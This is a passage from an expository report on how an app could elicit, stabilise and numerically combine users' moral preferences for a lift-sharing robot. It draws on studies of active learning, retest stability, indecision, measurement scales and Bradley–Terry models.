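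*Active learning* further reduces the number of questions by using the answers so far to pick the next one. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, describe it as a loop that chooses a pair, records the answer, and refits the model of the user to all the answers so far.

Suppose that after a few answers the best-fitting weights for Alice are 3 for an injury, 2 for a flight that is boarding and 1 for old age, and that a passenger's claim is the sum of his weights. Asking her to choose between an injured passenger and an elderly one would add little information, because their claims are 3 and 1 and her answer is already predictable. Asking her to choose between an injured passenger and an elderly one whose flight is boarding is much more useful, because both claims come to 3. If Alice picks the injured passenger,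 the program refits the weights so that an injury outweighs the other two conditions together, then looks for another pair with nearly equal claims.

This version of active learning always picks the pair that its current best model finds hardest to call. A Bayesian version keeps many possible sets of weights in play and picks the pair on which they disagree most. It scores each pair by

information gained = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

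where H is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no prediction in bits, equal to 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. Say two sets of weights are equally plausible. For one pair of passengers, the first set gives a 90 per cent chance that Alice chooses the injured passenger and the second gives 10 per cent. The average prediction is 50 per cent, so its uncertainty is 1 bit, while each prediction taken alone has an uncertainty of 0.47. The question is worth 0.53 bits. For another pair, both sets predict 50 per cent, and the question is worth nothing, because whichever way Alice answers, both sets remain equally plausible.

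The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* teaches that well-chosen comparisons can cut the cost of collecting answers by 80 per cent. Keswani and colleagues doubt that this general claim holds for moral questions. They compared both versions of active learning with random questions, using 50 simulated people for each setting. The cases had between 3 and 15 features, and each simulated person answered up to 50 questions. They then checked how often the learned weights predicted that person's choices in 1,000 new pairs.

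Active learning beat random questions as long as the simulated people kept the same weights. The researchers then changed the weights partway through, as might happen when someone first thinks carefully about an issue. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian version soon recovered. For people who had simplified their views to the one feature they already cared about most, it overtook random questions within ten more answers. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both kinds of active learning often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. This is because active learning, unlike random questioning, bases each question on earlier answers, and those answers reflected the old weights.

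Active learning's advantage over random questions also shrank when the program assumed the wrong kind of model. A program that adds up weights, for example, can't represent someone who gives an injury more weight when the injured person is old. When the simulated people used many such combinations, or relied on facts missing from the cases, the two methods did about equally badly.

Inconsistent answers did less damage when they were mistakes in choosing between two closely matched cases, and the Bayesian version kept its lead. When the weights themselves shifted a little with every question, it lost that lead in most settings. The kind of inconsistency real people show therefore matters, and the kidney study found that many participants' weights changed between sessions on different days.

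The simulations involved no people, so they show how active learning can fail but not how often it would. The designer of an airport app still has some reason for caution, because RobEthiChor's tests used 27 conditions and active learning already struggled with ten features. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight, which should help with users who are still making up their minds.

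Choosing better questions can't make up for facts missing from the cases. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) warns that if the designer describes the options badly, the results can't reflect what people think. Alice's answer about the injured and elderly passengers may depend on whether the next lift comes in one minute or ten. If the app doesn't include this, she will have to guess, and the program will treat her guess about the lift as a view about injuries.

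A user may also dislike both options. She might want the two passengers to toss a coin, or think that the airport should have built a bigger lift. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) studied algorithms that assign pupils to schools and argued that satisfying individual preferences over scarce places can hold back progress towards a fairer distribution. An app should offer "neither" as an answer, although a robot at the lift door can do little for a user who wants a bigger lift. If many users choose "neither", the airport should be told.

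Asking people to compare whole policies is one way around the narrowness of single cases. Johnston, Vossler and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, built a website where members of the public chose between policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients, based on UK data. Comparing policies suits a hospital or an airport choosing one rule for everybody, but single cases are easier to picture when building an individual's profile.

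### Interviews with clinicians

All these procedures require someone to write a list of dispositions, conditions or features. Interviews are a good way to find out what belongs on it.

In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues tried to define four principles of medical ethics precisely enough for a computer: beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. Over several months in 2023 and 2024, they held long discussions with three doctors from the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona.

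For beneficence and non-maleficence, they compare the patient's condition before and after treatment. The general form is

f(C, C′) = G(Σ gᵢ(cᵢ, cᵢ′)),

where cᵢ and cᵢ′ are the values of one criterion, such as pain, before and after. Each function gᵢ scores the change in one criterion, and G turns the total into a verdict on the principle. In the simplest version, gᵢ subtracts the later value from the earlier one and G leaves the sum alone, so a fall in pain from 3 to 1 adds 2.

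The doctors helped identify thirteen criteria, including frailty, expected survival, social support and discomfort. The discussions also produced three norms for autonomy: inform patients about the options unless they prefer not to know, respect their wishes, and do not pressure them. They produced nothing usable for justice, because judging whether one patient's treatment is just requires comparing it with how others were treated. In the introduction, the authors claim clear equations for beneficence and non-maleficence, but they leave both G and the gᵢ undefined in the later sections. They found that settling these through conversation took too long and would have captured the views of only three people.

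Months of expert time therefore produced a good vocabulary but no numbers, which is a reasonable result for an interview. An airport could use interviews in the same way, asking wheelchair users and assistance staff which facts matter at a lift before anyone grades anything. *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML* (Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the step from structured questions to letting people take part in design, and proposes ten axes for evaluating that participation. The distinction is useful here because a passenger who grades seventeen dispositions written by an engineer has less say than one who helped to choose them.

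To get the numbers, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues designed a questionnaire for ten doctors and nurses, using 150 invented but realistic patients. Two features are worth copying. The researchers favour cases where a treatment serves one principle at the expense of another, since these should reveal the most. They also separate forecasts from moral judgments. In the first phase, each participant predicts how treatment will change fifteen patients' conditions. In the second, each participant sees other patients, with the changes already filled in, and says only whether the treatment promoted or demoted each principle. An airport app should likewise tell Alice that Bob will miss his flight if he waits, so that her answer doesn't depend on how late she thinks he is.

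### Letting a language model ask the questions

A language model can hold something like an interview with every user. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 question people for five minutes and then predict their answers to new cases. One version made up examples for the user to judge, another asked yes-or-no questions, and a third asked open questions. A comparison group wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. The experiment had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each method in each of three domains.

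The moral domain was whether it is ever right to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 made significantly better predictions from users' answers to questions than with no information about the users, but not significantly better than from paragraphs the users wrote themselves. Yes-or-no questions led to somewhat better predictions than the paragraphs, but the moral experiment was too small to establish the difference. Users generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less.

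In one transcript, the model asked a participant about stealing from a large corporation to feed a family. He had no problem with that, but said it would be wrong to steal as revenge on the corporation. A fixed list would have contained that condition only if a designer had thought of it beforehand. At the airport, a conversation might similarly reveal that Alice would give way to an anxious passenger travelling alone but not to one with three friends.

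Current models would probably ask better questions and predict more accurately than GPT-4, but users are no more patient, so the five-minute limit is still realistic. Li and colleagues also tried replacing participants with people simulated by the model. This worked well for article recommendations and email addresses but not for moral questions, so a designer shouldn't assume that simulated passengers can replace real ones.

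A larger worry is that the interviewer may change the views it is supposed to record. Li and colleagues looked for this by comparing people the model had questioned with people who had only written a paragraph, and found that similar proportions said yes. But the comparison would miss changes in opposite directions, which cancel out in the average. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports two preregistered, randomized studies in which models given a moral outlook influenced people's moral inclinations. The two results are compatible, because a model that only asks questions puts less pressure on people than one with its own position. But even a neutral interviewer chooses what to ask about, and a run of questions about people who lie to get ahead in queues could leave Alice less generous than she was. The model should therefore propose grades for Alice to approve, and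 it should not comment on her answers.

### A workable sequence

The EXOSOUL researchers planned from the start to combine methods. In their 2022 design, a questionnaire gives each user a default profile, the software refines the profile from experience, and the user confirms the software's choices throughout. That order still makes sense, but the content of the steps needs to change because of what they and others have since found.

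Before passengers use the app, its designers should settle the list of conditions through interviews and run a pilot to remove the questions on which everyone agrees. The default profile can then be the median grades that earlier users gave in the same place. Adding personality types would improve it little. The app should use the defaults only for dispositions that Alice skips, and it should hide the defaults while she answers because seeing them would probably shift her grades towards them.

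Alice's questionnaire can take about ten minutes. Grading 17 dispositions for one airport takes about five at the pace of the 2022 study, and twelve paired choices take about five at the slower pace of the 2023 questionnaire. Eight of the pairs should be ones that her grades leave tied or nearly tied, which gets most of the benefit of active learning without elaborate software. The other four should be random, to check the grades. If Alice has graded injured people above elderly people but then sends an elderly man ahead of an injured one, the app should show her both answers and ask which she wants to keep. An optional conversation can cover anything the list left out.

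After that, the profile improves through use. A robot can't hold up a lift to ask whether it is doing the right thing, so it has to ask afterwards. Alice may complain when she has had to wait but say nothing when somebody else waited for her. A program that learned only from her complaints would make her robot favour her a little more every month, so it should also ask about some of the encounters in which someone waited for her.

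When Alice objects, the app also has to find out why before it changes a grade. Suppose she says her robot should not have let Bob go first. If she now thinks a boarding emergency matters less than she said, the app should lower the grade. If she is annoyed because the next lift was out of order and she waited twenty minutes, the grade may be right and the list of conditions may be incomplete.

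## How stable and how truthful the answers are

Alice's robot can end up with the wrong profile even if the questionnaire is careful and she tries to answer honestly. She might answer the same questions differently a week later, or answer consistently but act otherwise when a real stranger is waiting. Her answers might also be sound but the program's model of how she reaches them may be wrong. These failures look different in the data, and asking more questions helps with only some of them.

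### The same questions on another day

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices a session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, and the researchers reshuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details to make the pairs harder to recognise. They analysed responses from the people who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in a first study and 52 in a second.

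In the second study, participants stuck to their choice at least 99 per cent of the time on pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient. On the three pairs that divided participants, they went against their own usual choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

These figures understate how often two answers from the same person differ. Someone who picks patient A 86 per cent of the time will give two different answers 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The group average is lower because some people nearly always gave the same answer, while others split their choices almost evenly. The published averages and spreads imply that two answers to one of the divisive pairs would differ about 17 to 20 per cent of the time.

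Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, found a similar rate with a different method. They gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. Participants rated each sacrifice from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), and rated it again six to eight days later. About half of the ratings changed, by 1.9 points on average, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint. The share that crossed ranged from 8 per cent for one dilemma (95 per cent interval 5 to 11) to 20 per cent for another (16 to 26). The average correlation between first and second ratings was 0.66 (0.58 to 0.72). Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two general moral questionnaires were about as stable, which suggests that the changes are not specific to dilemmas about killing.

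Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact, and found that people changed their answers most when two patients' weighted totals were nearly equal. This is a problem for an app, because near-ties are also the most informative questions it can ask. The number of facts to compare explained little, since one of the pairs with 99 per cent stability differed on as many facts as the divisive kidney pairs. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause either. On the divisive pairs, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair.

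### Noise, learning and changes of mind

Alice's answers can change for several reasons. They may vary even though her view hasn't changed, which is *noise*. She may be *learning*, because she had never thought about lifts before and is still working out her view. Or she may have *changed her mind*, perhaps after a month on crutches. The program should average out noise, discard answers that Alice gave before she had worked out her view, and replace old answers after a change of mind. If it averages answers from before and after a change of mind, it may produce a grade that never matched her view.

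Two answers per person aren't enough to tell noise from a real change of view, but a third helps if many users give one. If noise is the only cause, and each person picks A with probability p independently each time, then people who switch between the first and second answers are equally likely to switch back or keep the new answer, since each pattern has probability p(1 − p). If clearly more of them keep the new answer, some have learnt something or changed their minds.

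Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back for a third round and analysed data from 241 of them. People who had already reversed a judgment had about five times the odds of reversing it again. Only 16 per cent of participants said they had changed their minds through thinking or discussion, and this group accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. The researchers conclude that reasons explain few of the changes. This seems right, but the high rate of further changes shows only that these people were unsettled, not that most of them returned to their first answer.

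Learning is easier to see when people have to explain their answers. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation, and 4 changed their opinions while talking. One first said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't count, then began to count them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

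People can have a moral outlook of their own even when their answers are unstable. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80 per cent of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73 per cent. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89 per cent. More than half of the apparent disagreement within a person could therefore come from fitting a model to a few dozen answers.

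### The order and wording of questions

The order of the questions can't explain the reversals that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found, because each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order both times. In the kidney study the order of details did change, but answers to the clear cases stayed the same 99 per cent of the time. If the order affected answers in that study, it must have done so mostly in close calls.

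Wording can matter much more. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, 72 per cent of people preferred a programme that would save 200 of 600 patients for certain to a gamble with the same expected result. When another group read that 400 would die under the certain programme, only 22 per cent chose it. Different people saw each wording, so the experiment doesn't show how many individuals would contradict themselves. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raised this objection to earlier research on moral framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and tested four kinds of framing effect by giving the same people both versions. An app can do the same by sometimes asking Alice who should take the lift and sometimes who should wait. If the wording changes her answer, the program should treat her as undecided on that pair.

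### Words and deeds

A user may give consistent answers and still act differently from what she says. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested this by giving 192 students a choice that appeared real. Each student saw two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse, wired to an electric shock machine. The experimenter said that the five would receive a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the one. The machine delivered no shocks. Of these students, 16 per cent declined to press the button, compared with 34 per cent of 83 other students who only imagined the situation.

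The two groups contained different people, so this comparison can't show that any individual said one thing and did another. Ratings that all the students gave to ten imaginary dilemmas, on a five-point scale, come closer to testing this. Among those who only imagined the mice, each extra point in favour of sacrificing one to save more roughly doubled the odds of saying they would press the button (an odds ratio of 2.14). Among those who faced the cages, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically distinguishable from no relationship. The ratings did predict how much doubt and discomfort students felt about pressing the button.

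Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. The published statistics imply a 95 per cent interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the odds ratio in the version presented as real, which includes the 2.14 from the imaginary version. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied to critics that the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.74. It could easily have missed a weaker relationship, however. Many students also suspected a trick. On average, they were 55 per cent certain that no shock would come, although allowing for their suspicion didn't change the results.

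The best later evidence comes from *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a larger study with more realistic stakes. In its two experiments, 794 participants could let two people receive a real, painful shock or direct it at a third person instead. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what they did, so a designer should treat questionnaire answers as useful but incomplete evidence about behaviour.

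Each participant made the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mainly to share the pain fairly. In a retest these people would look inconsistent, even though they were following a principle of taking turns. Alice may let Bob go first on Monday and expect to go first on Tuesday. A profile that grades only injuries, age and boarding times can't represent that expectation, but a designer could add a condition such as "gave way last time".

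Whether a robot should copy a user's words or her deeds depends on which she would defend. Elena, the retired nurse who hurries past injured people in crowds, doesn't live up to her stated priorities. The students with the mice may be the opposite case, since far fewer of them refused to act when the shock seemed real, and many would presumably stand by that choice. These cases suggest that words aren't always nobler than deeds, and that deeds aren't always more sincere.

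The better standard is what the user endorses after considering both the stated grade and the record. When the app asks Elena about the gap between the two, she may give a flattering answer, so it should ask again a week later before settling on a new grade. Until then, the robot should follow the grade she stated, because she has at least approved it as an instruction.

### People who don't add up points

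Most programs that learn moral preferences add up weights, as in the earlier example of paired choices. This is called a *linear model*:

u(A) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

where a₁ might be years on a waiting list and w₁ the importance of each year.

Keswani and colleagues found that people often reason in ways this formula can't capture. Ten of their 20 interviewees used thresholds or otherwise treated a fact in a non-linear way. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, when they thought the danger of staying on dialysis became serious. Two people considered a patient's children only if the children were young. Another considered the number of dependents only if the two patients' expected years of life were close.

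Many interviewees said that weighing and adding factors best described their approach, but when asked for the weights, they could say only which factors mattered more, not by how much. Alice may likewise be able to rank injury above old age without having any view on whether her grades for them should differ by one point or two.

Yes-or-no conditions avoid some of these difficulties. RobEthiChor records "boarding emergency" as present or absent, so it does not treat the difference between 90 and 80 minutes before departure like the difference between 15 and 5. But the designer, rather than Alice, decides when an emergency begins.

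Strict priorities are harder to represent. Suppose Alice thinks each condition, starting with injury, should outweigh all the lesser ones combined. A program that adds grades preserves these priorities only if each grade exceeds the sum of the lower ones, as 1, 2 and 4 do. A fourth condition would need a grade of at least 8, so a five-point scale can represent only three such conditions.

If a model repeats the same error even though the person answers consistently, that is a sign that the model is wrong. Suppose Alice sends the injured passenger first every time, but the program keeps predicting that she will prefer an elderly passenger with heavy luggage and a tight connection. More answers will not fix the error. The designer can fit several kinds of model, including thresholds and strict rankings, and keep the one that best predicts answers held back from the fitting. Comparing models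 this way requires more data, because a dozen choices can't show which combinations of conditions matter. It takes much less effort to ask Alice directly whether anything should always come first.

### Users who can't decide

Six of the 20 interviewees lacked confidence in their judgments, and some wanted to know more about the patients. If the app forces Alice to choose when she has no preference, she may pick at random, and the program will misclassify her indecision as noise.

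McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, treat indecision as an answer in its own right. They gave people 40 pairs of kidney patients and let one group express indecision. They then fitted mathematical models to the answers, assuming that each person scores patients with a linear formula like the one above. A simple version of the idea adds a margin, m:

- choose A if u(A) − u(B) > m;
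- choose B if u(B) − u(A) > m;
- otherwise, toss a coin.

Suppose Alice's weights are 3 for an injury and 2 for a flight that is boarding. The weights differ by 1, so she sends the injured passenger first if her margin is 0.5 but is undecided if it is 1.5. The program can estimate the margin together with the weights by finding the combination that best matches her answers. McElfresh and colleagues left out 26 people who could express indecision but never did, so their comparison of models applies to people who are at least sometimes undecided.

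Alice may be undecided because the two options seem close, because both passengers have such strong claims that turning either away would feel wrong, or because she has no idea how to compare an injury with a missed flight. The wording of the undecided option should let her say which. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) put similar choices to language models, with "Flip a coin" as the third answer in one experiment and descriptions such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" in another. These answers aren't interchangeable, because a user who says that both passengers deserve the lift hasn't accepted a coin flip as a way to choose between them.

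RobEthiChor's acceptance rule does not account for indecision. When Alice considers two claims equal, her robot refuses, which treats her lack of a preference as a reason to press her own case.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to reduce noise is to repeat questions. If Alice departs from her usual choice 14 per cent of the time, the majority of three answers will be wrong only about 5 per cent of the time, as long as her lapses are independent. But if she chooses one option 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, asking three times reduces the error only from 40 to 35 per cent. In that case, the app should record that she is undecided and stop asking.

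People tire of answering the same questions repeatedly. Only 29 of the 82 people recruited for the larger kidney study answered everything in all ten sessions. But 262 of the 288 people whom Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited to a short third round completed it on time, for a dollar and a small bonus. Passengers are not paid, so an app should repeat perhaps four close pairs, once, about a week later. That would take less than two minutes.

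The app can also store an interval with each grade. In test theory, the typical error in a single answer is estimated as the spread of answers between people multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the retest correlation. If users' grades for injured people have a standard deviation of 1.2 and r is 0.66, as in the retested dilemmas, the typical error is 0.7 of a grade. A recorded 4 could then mean anything from about 2.6 to the top of the scale, and a difference of one grade between two dispositions could easily be noise. The robot should account for this uncertainty, since a single grade can decide who gets the lift. The calculation assumes that differences between grades are meaningful. A designer who doubts this can instead store the highest and lowest grades that Alice gave on different days.

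Wide intervals often overlap, and the robot then has to ask Alice or abstain. Of the 20 kidney interviewees, 17 wanted cautious use of AI with substantial human oversight, which favours asking. But people took about nine seconds on average to answer a divisive kidney pair, and Alice would also have to notice and read the question while a lift door stood open. The app should therefore ask about likely close decisions beforehand, for instance while she waits at check-in.

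Abstaining is quicker, but it means the fallback rule determines the outcome. If Alice has said that she would toss a coin, the robots should toss one instead of using that rule. The people affected care about the result even when the person deciding is indifferent, as Boerstler and colleagues point out about kidney patients. A fair coin seems acceptable when the stake is a few minutes' wait, but using one to allocate a kidney would need a much stronger defence.

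Finally, the app should date every grade so that it can tell recent answers from old ones and replace grades after a change of mind. These retest studies lasted only two or three weeks, so they give no basis for choosing an expiry date. Checking for change makes more sense than discarding grades on a fixed schedule. Before a trip, the app could repeat four of Alice's earlier close pairs. If noise alone changes each answer 18 per cent of the time, at least two of the four will differ on about 15 per cent of trips, but at least three will differ on only 2 per cent. Three or more changed answers would be a good reason to ask her to grade her dispositions again. The check takes a minute or two per trip, and it will miss a change of mind about anything those four pairs don't cover.

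## Turning answers into numbers that can be added

Even if Alice's grades are careful and stable, the total her robot calculates from them can be meaningless. The grades may be on the wrong kind of scale for adding, or it may be impossible to add moral claims at all.

### What the five grades can carry

Mathematical theories treat measurement as mapping relations in the world onto relations among numbers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. If Alice thinks an injury gives a stronger claim than old age, the injury should get the larger number, but 4 and 3 would represent that belief as well as 40 and 1. Scale types differ in how freely one set of numbers can replace another, and Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) list the replacements each type permits.

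- On an *ordinal* scale, only order carries meaning, as with finishing positions in a race. Any relabelling that keeps the order is permitted.
- On an *interval* scale, differences carry meaning too. The permitted relabellings multiply every number by the same positive constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.
- On a *ratio* scale, ratios also carry meaning, and zero means "none". The only permitted relabelling is multiplication by a positive constant, as in converting metres to feet.

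The psychologist S. S. Stevens argued that researchers should use only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains. Similarly, a conclusion is *meaningful* if it holds for every legitimate set of numbers. Marchant gives the example of two cans of corn rated from 1 (cold) to 5 (warm). The claim that one can is twice as warm as the other is meaningless, because nothing about the cans makes 4 a better label than 17 for the second-warmest rating.

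The table applies this test to Alice's grades. Each row assigns the five grades a different set of numbers but keeps their order, and the robot then adds the numbers as before.

| Numbers for the five grades | Two conditions at the second grade against one at the third | Three conditions at the second grade against one at the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 against 3 | 6 against 5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 against 2 | 3 against 4 |
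| 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 | 4 against 5 | 6 against 7 |

If the five grades are numbered 1 to 5 as usual, two conditions graded 2 outweigh one graded 3, because they add up to 4. If the grades are numbered 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 instead, the two conditions still add up to 4, but the third grade now counts as 5 and outweighs them. If Alice's grades are ordinal, both sets of numbers describe her equally well, so her robot's decision depends on which set a programmer picked.

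Even equal steps between the grades would not be enough. The second row subtracts 1 from every grade, which an interval scale permits, but the first comparison becomes a tie and the second is reversed because the side with more conditions loses more points. Adding up different numbers of conditions requires a ratio scale, on which zero means that a condition gives no claim at all. RobEthiChor's lowest grade is 1, so a user who gives heavy luggage a 1 because she thinks it shouldn't count still adds a point to the claim of everyone with a large suitcase. An app should therefore offer a zero and describe it as "no reason to go first".

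Researchers routinely average ratings of this kind, and some deny that the type of scale restricts which statistics they can use. In *Measured Inference*, Mayo-Wilson describes nearly 80 years of controversy over this question and takes the intermediate position that even if measurement theory were irrelevant to statistics, scientists would need it to connect statistical results to their broader hypotheses. The robot's case is similar. The average of a thousand users' ratings may predict something useful whatever the scale, but when Alice's robot gives up the lift because 4 is more than 3, its decision depends on a claim about how strong she thinks each passenger's need is.

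### When claims can be summed

Adding the grades for single conditions may not reproduce a person's preferences, even if each grade is accurate. Suppose that when both passengers are travelling alone, Alice would send an elderly man ahead of an injured one because the elderly man is more likely to get lost. When both have companions, she would send the injured man first. No set of grades can reproduce both choices, because being alone adds the same amount to each man's total and so cannot change which is larger.

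Alice's choices violate a condition that the decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa call *preferential independence*. A group of considerations is preferentially independent of the rest if a person's ranking of options that differ only in that group does not depend on what the options have in common. A sum can represent a person's preferences over three or more considerations only if every group is independent in this way. Keeney and Raiffa show that independence also guarantees a suitable sum when the considerations are quantities that vary smoothly, such as minutes or money. For yes-or-no conditions, independence is necessary but does not guarantee that suitable grades exist.

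Overlapping conditions are a common problem. A passenger may be elderly, walk slowly and use a stick. If a designer lists these as three conditions, the robot counts much the same difficulty three times. Designers usually fix this by merging the overlapping conditions into one, such as "has difficulty walking", or by adding a combination, such as "elderly and alone", with its own grade.

To test for independence, an app can ask about the same two passengers twice, changing only a condition they share. The 17 conditions form 136 pairs, and two passengers who differ on one pair could share any of the other 15 conditions, so there are 2,040 possible tests. Designers should use a pilot to run the tests where independence seems most likely to fail, rather than give them to passengers.

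### Rules that limit or replace the sum

The last column of the table shows a different problem, which is that several minor needs can outweigh an emergency. One passenger has heavy luggage, doesn't know the airport and is slightly anxious in crowds, and Alice grades each of these at 2. The other has a medical emergency, which she grades at 5. The first passenger's needs add up to 6, more than the emergency's 5. Few users would accept this result, and many would object to the method itself, because they think that no number of small inconveniences should outweigh an emergency.

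*Strict priority* is consistent with that view. The robot compares the most serious condition on each side and looks at the next most serious only if those are equal. This requires only an ordering of the conditions, so changing the grade numbers without changing their order never changes the robot's decisions. But a passenger with one condition graded 4 takes priority over a passenger with three graded 3, even if Alice thinks the difference between those grades is slight.

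A narrower method is the *veto*. Alice names a few conditions, such as a medical emergency, that settle the matter regardless of the totals. The robot adds up grades only when neither side has a veto or both do, so it still uses the sum for ordinary cases, where trade-offs seem reasonable. The designer has to keep the list of vetoes short, because if every condition is a veto, none takes priority over the others.

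With a *threshold*, a condition counts only once it reaches a certain grade. The robot could ignore everything below grade 3 whenever the other passenger has a condition graded 5. This also needs only the order of the grades, but it makes decisions change abruptly, since anxiety that is ignored at grade 2 can count at grade 3. A designer could instead cap the total contribution of minor conditions, say at 3 points, but this again assumes that points can be added.

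For the lift, a sum with one or two vetoes seems the best compromise. The vetoes protect people in emergencies, and the smaller claims can still be added together. This addition still requires numbers on the right kind of scale.

### Weights from choices

Alice finds it hard to say how many points an injury deserves, but she can choose between two passengers. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns such choices into numbers. It gives each option i a positive score pᵢ and assumes that

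P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

If uᵢ is the natural logarithm of pᵢ, the same model becomes

P(i chosen over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ)),

which is the *logit model* for two options. It has a simple interpretation. Each time Alice chooses, the utility of each option is a fixed part, u, plus a random part, and she picks the option with the higher total. If the random parts follow a particular bell-like distribution, the formula results. The logarithm of the odds then equals the difference uᵢ − uⱼ.

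Suppose the app shows Alice 20 pairs with one injured and one elderly passenger, and she sends the injured one first in 15. The odds are 15 to 5, or 3 to 1, and the difference in utility is ln 3, about 1.1. The uncertainty is large. A standard 95 per cent range for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ = 0.75, n = 20 and z = 1.96. It runs from about 0.53 to 0.89, which corresponds to odds anywhere between 1.1 to 1 and 8 to 1. Alice may barely favour the injured, or she may favour them heavily. Twenty answers about one pair of conditions are also more than the whole of the ten-minute questionnaire proposed earlier would provide.

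There is a deeper difficulty, which more answers would not remove. Choice frequency mixes the strength of a preference with the consistency of the person who holds it. If c stands for consistency, the model is really

P(i chosen over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−c(uᵢ − uⱼ)),

and the choices reveal only the product of c and the difference in utility. A user who cares twice as much as Alice but answers half as consistently will also choose the injured passenger 15 times in 20. A user with a mild preference who never wavers will choose the injured passenger 20 times in 20, and the fitted difference will be infinite.

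Waiting time can serve as a common unit for the weights. If the questions also vary how long each passenger would have to wait, the program can also fit a weight for each minute. Suppose Alice's weights are 1.1 for an injury and 0.11 for a minute. She would send an injured passenger first unless the other would have to wait more than ten minutes longer. If she answered twice as consistently, both weights would double and the ten minutes would stay the same. This works as long as she is about equally consistent throughout and each extra minute matters about as much as the last.

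The questions also have to set the zero point of the scale. If every question compares one condition with one other, the answers determine only the differences between weights, and adding 1 to every weight would fit them equally well. As the table showed, that can change who gets the lift. So some questions should compare a passenger who has two conditions with one who has a single condition or none. Weights fitted to the answers will then be on a ratio scale, which the sum requires.

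### Kidneys, roads and driverless cars

Researchers have applied these models to moral choices in at least three settings. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm decides which swaps take place. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, first asked 100 people which facts about patients ought to count. The most common answers were age (80 people), health-related behaviour (53) and general health (44), though the instructions had given age as an example. The researchers used these answers to create eight hypothetical patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people then judged all 28 possible pairs of patients.

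Participants chose the young, healthy, light-drinking patient in 94 per cent of his comparisons and the patient with the opposite traits in 6 per cent of his. The favourite's Bradley–Terry score was set at 1, and the runner-up, who differed only in having had cancer, scored 0.24. Freedman and colleagues warn that this means very few people would choose the second patient, not that saving the first is four times as important.

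These scores also allow a rough check of preferential independence, which the researchers did not report. Heavy drinking divides a patient's score by 6 to 10, whatever the patient's age and cancer history. In this model, adding utilities is the same as multiplying scores, so a fairly steady ratio suggests that a sum describes the group well. It is weaker evidence about individuals, since combinations that matter to some people can cancel out in pooled answers.

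The algorithm gives strict priority to the number of transplants. It first finds the largest possible number, then adds up the scores to choose among the solutions that achieve it. Freedman and colleagues had good reason to use this order, because nobody had asked participants to compare two patients of one type with three of another, so the scores could not justify giving up a transplant. In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62 per cent of patients found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, the most favoured patients found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Nearly all of the effect was on patients and donors whose blood types make them hard to match.

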